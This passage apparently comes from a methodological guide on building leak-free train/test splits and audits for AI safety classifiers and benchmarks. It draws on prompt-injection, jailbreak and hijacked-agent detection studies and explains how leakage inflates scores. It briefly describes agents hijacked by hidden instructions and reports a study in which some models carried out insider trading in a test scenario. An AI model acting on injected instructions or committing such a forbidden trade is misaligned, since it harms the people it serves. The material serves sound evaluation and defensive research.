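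They computed their intervals by resampling the 117 clusters of runs that shared a user task. The cluster is the right unit because repeating the split adds no new tasks. The spread between folds is not a standard error, since any two of the five training sets share most of their seeds.

Cross-validation suits development that a program can repeat from scratch for each fold. A person who has read the failures in one fold and rewritten the system prompt will still remember those failures when working on the next. Five-fold cross-validation also evaluates the development procedure rather than the final system, because it tests five slightly different systems, while the one that ships has usually been trained on all the data.

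Cross-validation results also become optimistic when developers use them to choose between many settings, because the best score is partly luck. Developers then need a separate test that they run only once. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) followed this rule with an ordinary three-way split. It compared 20 configurations of a detector on validation data and ran only the best one on the test data. That configuration's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.993 in validation and 0.983 in the test.

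Lee used the validation part seven times during development, and five of the six systems then scored lower on the test part. Part of the drop may be because the chosen settings did well on the validation part by chance, but the two parts also contain different families, and those in the test part may be harder.

### What the split holds out

A split by seed is only one possibility. The right level depends on what would be new when someone uses the system:

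| Held out of development | Claim the test can support |
|---|---|
| Wordings | New wordings of requests the developers know |
| Seeds | New requests of the same kind, in familiar templates |
| Templates | Familiar requests in new templates |
| Attack or harm family | Kinds of attack or harm the developers did not work on |
| Source, such as a whole benchmark | Requests from other writers or generators |

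A random split of distinct renderings is appropriate if the claim covers only new wordings of the same seeds. For example, an assistant at a library kiosk might handle a fixed list of 60 requests, and its developers could reasonably train on all of them. It would be a mistake to quote the result as a failure rate for requests outside that list.

The benchmark in *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tests whether injected instructions can make a model give harmful medical advice. Its 9,697 items are split 80/10/10, explicitly by source question, so all variants of a question stay in the same part. The rules that turn questions into attacks, six for direct attacks and ten for attacks hidden in documents, occur in every part, so Lee, Jang and Choi make no claim about new families of attack.

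The test split is also smaller than the total suggests. The paper reports 8,515 judgments of attacks across 13 models and five defence settings, which implies 131 attacks. The published percentages imply that 67 are direct and 64 hidden. Even if all 67 direct attacks were independent, a harm rate of 69% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) published 12,536 synthetic records of AI agents at work, some of them hijacked by hidden instructions. A language model wrote the records from 250 task templates, about 50 per template. The default 70/15/15 split balances category and subject area but puts every template into all three parts, so they say it does not measure performance on new tasks. A second split keeps each template in one part. It was easy to balance because nearly every template occurs in all four categories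 of record. Hijacked records make up 45.0% of its test part and 44.2% of the whole set.

| Data | Size | Grouped by | Parts | What development and test still share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 563,216 pairs from 9,968 questions | Question text | Five folds | Attack techniques, the 16 models |
| MPIB | 9,697 items | Source question | 80/10/10 | Attack rules |
| AgentDrift, second split | 12,536 records from 250 templates | Task template | 9,081 / 1,733 / 1,722 | Tools, invented users, the model that wrote the records |
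| Lee's analytics benchmark | 400 tasks | Template family | 240 / 80 / 80 | The two invented databases |

Jeon and colleagues also tested on two sources they had held out entirely, JailbreakBench and AILuminate, using 42,899 answers to 1,400 items. This is a stronger test in principle, but JailbreakBench took some of its requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, which are in the training corpus. The labels also describe the requests instead of the answers, so a classifier could score well by recognising harmful requests, the shortcut the grouped split was meant to block.

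### How much the level matters

Abbasi and colleagues compared splits at several levels on AgentDrift. The table gives results for two of their detectors for hijacked agents. One uses general features of an agent's behaviour and counts of the tools it called, and the other uses the sequence of tools. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random hijacked record above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

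| Held out of training | Tool counts and behaviour | Tool sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Single records (default split) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Task templates | about 0.02 higher | about 0.02 lower |
| A subject area with all its tools | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark (tested on AgentDojo) | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Neither change in the second line is distinguishable from zero. Holding out the invented users and their contacts made no detectable difference either, although in most subject areas the user's identity often indicated a record's category. These detectors mostly relied on other cues. But all tasks in a subject area use the same tools, so a split by task doesn't measure performance with new tools.

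Holding out a subject area changed which detector performed best. The sequence detector was better on the default split but worse in all five held-out areas. It had a code for unknown tools, but that code never appeared in training, so its response to a new tool was arbitrary. Randomly replacing 20% of the tool names in training with the code raised its scores in the held-out areas to between 0.75 and 0.87. Results from the default split alone would have given no reason to try this.

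The thresholds from training also failed. The detector based on tool counts raised false alarms on 12% to 32% of harmless records in familiar subject areas and on 50% to 72% in new ones.

Even a new subject area can be too similar to the old ones. A classifier trained on the full text of AgentDrift records scored at least 0.98 in every held-out subject area but only 0.52 on AgentDojo. The same kind of classifier scored almost 1.00 on new AgentDojo tasks when trained on AgentDojo, so those records can be classified. One language model wrote all of AgentDrift, and its writing had recognisable habits for each category. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training records and 5% of hijacked ones. AgentDojo differs from AgentDrift in its tools, attacks, source of records and meaning of labels, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed to the drop in score.

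### Holding out seeds and templates together

To claim that a system works on new requests in new templates, a tester has to hold out both. Suppose each of the 60 seeds appears in the same ten general-purpose templates, which makes a grid of 600 cells. The tester keeps back 18 seeds and three templates:

| | 7 development templates | 3 test templates |
|---|---|---|
| 42 development seeds | 294 cells for development | 126 mixed cells |
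| 18 test seeds | 126 mixed cells | 54 cells for the test |

A mixed cell shares its seed with one part and its template with the other, so it cannot go into either. The tester has to discard these 252 cells, or 42% of the grid. The test set contains only 9% of the grid, because it combines 30% of the seeds with 30% of the templates.

The mixed cells can still help explain a result, as long as the developers never see them. If the model does well on new seeds in familiar templates but badly on familiar seeds in new templates, the templates are probably the problem.

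The new templates must also differ in substance from the development templates. If a tester holds out only some of the 32 combinations of opener, role and closing line in the invented set, each phrase in them will still occur in development. Holding out every template that uses a particular role is stricter, but the test then samples only one new role.

Existing benchmarks are often too small for a double holdout. MPIB has about 67 direct attacks in its test set. Also reserving two of the six direct-attack rules for testing would leave only about 22, assuming all six rules were equally common.

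## Checking a split for leakage

A split by cluster prevents leakage only if the clusters are correct. If someone records even one paraphrase as a new seed, a test request can end up in the development data. An audit of the finished files catches most such mistakes, and a program can run most of the audit each time the files change.

### The audit

1. For each seed, template and family number, check whether it occurs in more than one part.
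2. Normalise and hash every text, and check whether any hash occurs in more than one part.
3. For each test item, find the most similar development item. Sort these pairs by similarity and read the closest ones.
4. Predict each test item's label by copying the label of its nearest development neighbour, and check whether this beats a guess that ignores the neighbour.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
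|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Recorded variants of one seed or template in two parts | Missing or wrong records, two seeds that ask for the same thing |
| Normalised texts | Exact copies, even under different numbers | Any rewording |
| Nearest neighbours | Near-copies and paraphrases that the records miss | Paraphrases that the similarity measure scores as unrelated |
| Neighbour's label | Resemblance that a classifier could exploit | Leakage through a system prompt or a threshold |

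Whether an overlap in step 1 is a fault depends on the claim, so the analyst should write down which numbers may overlap before looking at the counts.

The normalisation in step 2 should be light. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) converted its texts to NFKC and removed extra spaces, but kept punctuation and common words because they can help a detector recognise an attack. It then used the normalised texts to filter out leaks between its development pool and final test sets.

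Finding no shared texts is weak evidence that a split is free of leakage. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) used hashes to check a random split of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and reports no overlap. But putting a new request into an old template changes the hash, so this check could not have found a template that occurred in both parts.

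*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), which presents a detector of such attacks, compares prompts by meaning instead, because two collections of attacks may share little exact text and still consist of near-paraphrases of one template. Its audit covers 14 public sources and holds out each one in turn. For every prompt in the held-out source, it records the embedding similarity to the nearest prompt of the same class in the other sources.

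The analyst has to read the pairs, because no threshold reliably separates paraphrases from unrelated questions. By word overlap, the library question was closer to a question about a parking ticket than to its own paraphrase. The analyst should read down the sorted list until a long stretch contains no paraphrases, and then read a random sample. If one item is read from each of 100 randomly chosen test clusters and no paraphrase turns up, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of leaking clusters. This bound doesn't cover paraphrases that the similarity search failed to find.

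Step 4 tests whether the remaining resemblance would help a classifier. Suppose the labels in the invented set are the older model's verdicts, and each test item's nearest neighbour is another rendering chosen at random from the same seed, as might happen after a row split. The neighbour of a failing rendering also fails 42% of the time, while the neighbour of a passing one fails only 2.4% of the time. After a clean cluster split, both figures should be near 4% unless similar seeds tend to fail together. Overall accuracy would not reveal the leak, because copying the neighbour's verdict is right 95.4% of the time and always predicting a pass is right 96% of the time.

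Good predictions don't prove that the split leaks. If the label is whether a request is harmful, a clean split may also give good predictions, because one request for a weapon resembles another. The analyst can remove the test items with the closest neighbours and repeat the prediction. If the predictions get much worse, that suggests the removed items were paraphrases of their neighbours.

### What audits have found

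The first version of the Kinyarwanda medical project had a million generated rows, which Bayizere split in two ways, by phrase and by family. The file describing the family split contained these counts from its first commit:

| Count | Value |
|---|---|
| Evaluation rows whose phrase is also in training | 114,321 (all of them) |
| Phrases in both parts | 50 |
| Exact texts in both parts | 0 |
| Families in both parts | 0 |

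People looked only at the last two counts, which were correctly zero. But holding out a family did not hold out its phrases, and the phrase determined the label, so a classifier could have learned the label of every evaluation row from the training data. An audit program should stop with an error when it finds a forbidden overlap, because a number in a file is easy to ignore.

The project also had a leak between its two splits. 89.2% of the rows in the family evaluation set occurred word for word in the training data of the phrase split, so a model trained on one split could not be fairly tested on the other. In the second version of the corpus, the overlap is 100% in both directions. An audit has to compare the training and test files that a team used together, even if each split is clean by itself.

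A benchmark's splits may overlap by design. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that use tools on 600 attack cases. Its "representative" and "hard" splits both share task identifiers with those 600. In the tests with working tools, which covered five models, the shared cases account for 570 results (114 cases) for the representative split and 110 results (22 cases) for the hard split.

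Without added defences, the agents caused harm in 4.1% of all runs, 3.2% of the representative ones and 9.1% of the hard ones. Tian and colleagues present the last two figures as overlap diagnostics. They don't independently confirm the first, because it includes the same runs, and the 9.1% reflects only ten harmful runs. A developer who tuned a defence on the representative split and then tested it on the 600 cases would be testing it on 114 cases already used for tuning. Comparing the identifiers in the two sets reveals this overlap in seconds.

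Qiu's first pilot leaked because Qiu split the data by template rather than by original question. Qiu divided the GSM-Symbolic templates into a pilot and a held-out set separately at each difficulty level, although templates at different levels come from the same questions. No template was in both sets, but over 20 random splits, the pilot used 32 to 37 original questions, of which 28 to 37 were also in the held-out set.

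Qiu then split by question and recomputed the results from the same answers. For the ordinary score, the pilot's ρ changed from 0.73 to 0.74, and the predicted ratio for ten templates from 3.48 to 3.49. The measured ratio was 3.52 both times. The leak probably did little harm because a pilot contributes only a few variance estimates, which contain little information about particular questions.

The chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right was more sensitive. Its ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and with ten templates, the share of intervals that contained the true value fell from 80% to 76%. The clean pilot's smaller size, 15 questions instead of about 35, may explain some of this. A clean pilot with 24 questions gave a ρ of 0.42 again.

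In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) describe a split that passed its audit. They studied safety filters for image generators and had a language model rewrite 4,616 standard English prompts in five dialects. To retrain one of the filters, they split the data 90/10 and kept each base prompt in the same part as its five dialect versions.

Kim and colleagues found no base prompt and no exact text in both the training and test sets. They also measured 5-gram similarity, which reflects how many short runs of text two prompts share. The highest value between the sets was 0.68, for a single pair. They conclude that the test set is not a paraphrase of the training set. These results are good evidence against copied or lightly edited prompts, but they could miss paraphrases, because two people can describe the same scene and share few runs of text. The conclusion would be safer if they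 had also compared the prompts by embedding and read the closest pairs.

### Measuring the effect on a score

An audit finds leaks but doesn't measure how much they change the test score. To estimate that, a tester can train the same safety classifier on a row split and on a cluster split. Both splits should have the same number of rows in each part and the same share of harmful items. The difference between the two test scores is a first estimate of the effect. Repeating the comparison over ten or more random divisions gives a better one, because the score on a cluster split depends heavily on which seeds end up in the test set.

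Pinjari and Saint-Germain ran all the experiments in *DriftNet* on AgentDrift's second split, which divides the data by task template, so their results don't show how much a row split would have added to the scores. Abbasi and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on the same data and found no detectable difference for two other detectors. So leakage can occur without a visible effect, at least for detectors that use simple features of an agent's behaviour.

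Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a large gap in scores when using a stricter split. Fomin trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to recognise malicious prompts. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, two of which Fomin merged because they used identical system prompts. Each score below is the chance that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one.

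| Test data | Score |
|---|---|
| Random fifth of all the prompts, in five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of six of the datasets | 0.997 |
| A dataset left out of training entirely, each in turn | 0.912 |

The gap between results from cross-validation and results from leaving out whole datasets was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models. The official test sets did not reveal this gap because their prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. Accuracy on these six datasets fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points when the whole dataset was left out.

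Much of the gap may come from probes recognising which dataset a prompt belongs to. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe that recognises the dataset can often classify the prompt correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But single-label datasets cannot explain the whole gap, because it was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

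### Harder data or removed leakage

A stricter split can give a lower score even if the looser split did not leak, because the held-out data may be harder or the training data less varied. Fomin's comparison mixes these effects with leakage, since a new dataset has new topics, formats and attacks as well as fewer related examples in the training data.

A shortage of training prompts is unlikely to explain the gap, because leaving out one of 17 datasets removes about 6% of the prompts on average, while five-fold cross-validation removes 20%. However, the pooled score may exaggerate the gap because it ranks prompts from different datasets by the outputs of different probes, whose scales may differ. The accuracy figures for single datasets do not depend on this ranking.

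The share of harmful items can also change between splits. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* lists a jailbreak share of 55% for its random split and 97% for a split by source. If those shares hold in the test data, a classifier that flags everything would be 55% accurate on the first and 97% accurate on the second, so accuracy would not be comparable between the two.

A row split and a cluster split differ in more than leakage, even when both are made from the same file. In the invented set, a row split leaves renderings of all 60 seeds in the training data, while a cluster split leaves only renderings of the seeds assigned to development. The classifier may do worse after a cluster split simply because it has seen fewer kinds of request.

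A better comparison keeps the test items fixed and changes only whether their relatives are in training. With 15 renderings of each seed, the invented set allows this design:

| | Without relatives | With relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10 renderings from each of 40 other seeds | 10 from each of 20 other seeds and 10 from each of the 20 test seeds |
| Training size | 400 renderings, 40 seeds | 400 renderings, 40 seeds |
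| Test data | 5 renderings from each of the 20 test seeds | The same 100 renderings |

The test is equally hard in both columns, and the training sets have the same size and number of seeds. The tester should repeat the comparison with different test seeds and keep the mix of harm categories and labels the same in both training sets. If the classifier in the right column scores higher on average, the relatives caused the difference. If the two classifiers score the same but an ordinary row split still gives a higher score than a cluster split, that gap more likely comes from training variety or test difficulty.

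For a collection like Fomin's, a tester could run ordinary cross-validation but remove from each training fold only the close neighbours of the test prompts. As a control, the tester would remove the same number of random prompts from the same datasets. If the score stayed near 0.996 in both cases, close paraphrases would explain little of the drop to 0.912.

Reporting results on new requests and new conditions separately also makes a drop easier to interpret. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, keeps each seed family within one part of the split and has separate tests for disguised attacks, harmless prompts that look suspicious, and changes of subject or structure. If a detector does well on the main test and badly on one of these, leakage of seed families into the main test is unlikely to explain the difference, provided the prompts are grouped into families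 correctly.

### Leakage that a split cannot stop

Developers can learn from a test set without reading any of it. Suppose they try 20 versions of a system prompt on the same 400 unrelated requests and keep the one with the lowest failure rate. If every version has a true failure rate of 10%, each result has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 results would average about 7.2% if their errors were independent. But the errors are correlated because the versions answer the same requests, and at a correlation of 0.5, the lowest result would average about 8.0%.

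Clustering makes this worse. If the 400 requests were paraphrases with a design effect of 6.6, the standard error would rise to 3.9 points. The best of the 20 versions would then appear to fail about 5% of the time, so the prompt would seem to have halved the failure rate when it had no effect.

The remedy is to make every choice on data outside the test set. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* used only its development pool for model fitting, feature selection and threshold tuning, and kept three external test sets for the final evaluation. It also repeated the work with two more random divisions of the pool, in case the first had given good results by chance. *PIDS-Bench* publishes SHA-256 checksums of its parts, but a team also needs a log of every test run and of who saw the result.

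Published prompts can also enter a model's training data, where the tester can't control the split. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examined one such prompt, an insider-trading scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in November 2023. Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 in each of four classes: much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. Each model received each prompt 100 times, and the violation rate is the share of runs in which the model carried out the trade.

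Qwen 3's violation rate was about 31% on the published prompt, but close to zero on the much shorter variants and low on the much longer ones. Llama 3.3's rate was also close to zero on the much shorter variants, but exceeded 85% on the published prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Aithos suggests that exposure to the prompt in training gave Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 a narrow blind spot. If so, leakage made these models look less safe, whereas leakage into a developer's own training data usually makes a system look better.

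The results fit that explanation but are weak evidence for it. Aithos inferred exposure from the models' training cut-off dates and did not find the prompt in any training data. Claude Haiku 3, which should not have seen the prompt, also failed more often on it and on variants of similar length. Qwen 3 failed about as often on variants of similar length as on the published text, so memory of the exact words cannot be the main cause. The prompt may also have become well known because it worked unusually well on GPT-4, in which case most rewordings would work less well on any similar model.

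The study covers only one scenario. It also describes Llama 3.3 inconsistently, reporting almost perfect refusal on much longer variants in one passage and high violation rates in another. A stronger test would compare many published scenarios with unpublished ones of similar length and structure, ideally on versions of one model trained with and without the published texts.

Whatever caused these failures, a tester who uses a published prompt cannot tell whether the result reflects the kind of request or that particular text. Paraphrasing the prompt gives some protection against memorised wording, but every paraphrase still belongs to the exposed cluster. To make a claim about new requests, the tester needs new seeds and should keep them private.

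### Repairing a leaking set

1. Add the missing links to the records and merge the clusters they connect.
2. Assign every merged cluster that contains a development item to development.
3. Discard its items from the test.
4. Recompute the failure rate and its interval from the remaining test items, and publish them beside the old figures.
5. Run the audit again, since a new link may connect further clusters.

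If the system has not changed, the tester can reuse the stored answers in step 4. A team that adds the discarded items to its training data has a new system and must run the whole test again.

Suppose an audit finds that two of the invented set's 18 test seeds are rewordings of development seeds. Discarding them leaves 240 renderings and lowers the effective sample size from about 41 to 36. At a failure rate of 4%, the standard error rises only from 3.1 to 3.2 percentage points. The tester should also check whether the two seeds were the only ones about a particular harm.

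If development is fully automated, the team can instead delete the related development items, retrain the classifier from scratch and keep the test intact. This does not work for a system prompt written by someone who has read those items. If the team has repeatedly tuned against the overall test score, discarding a few clusters does not help either, because every test item contributed to that score. In that case, the old test becomes development data, and the team has to write new seeds for the next one.
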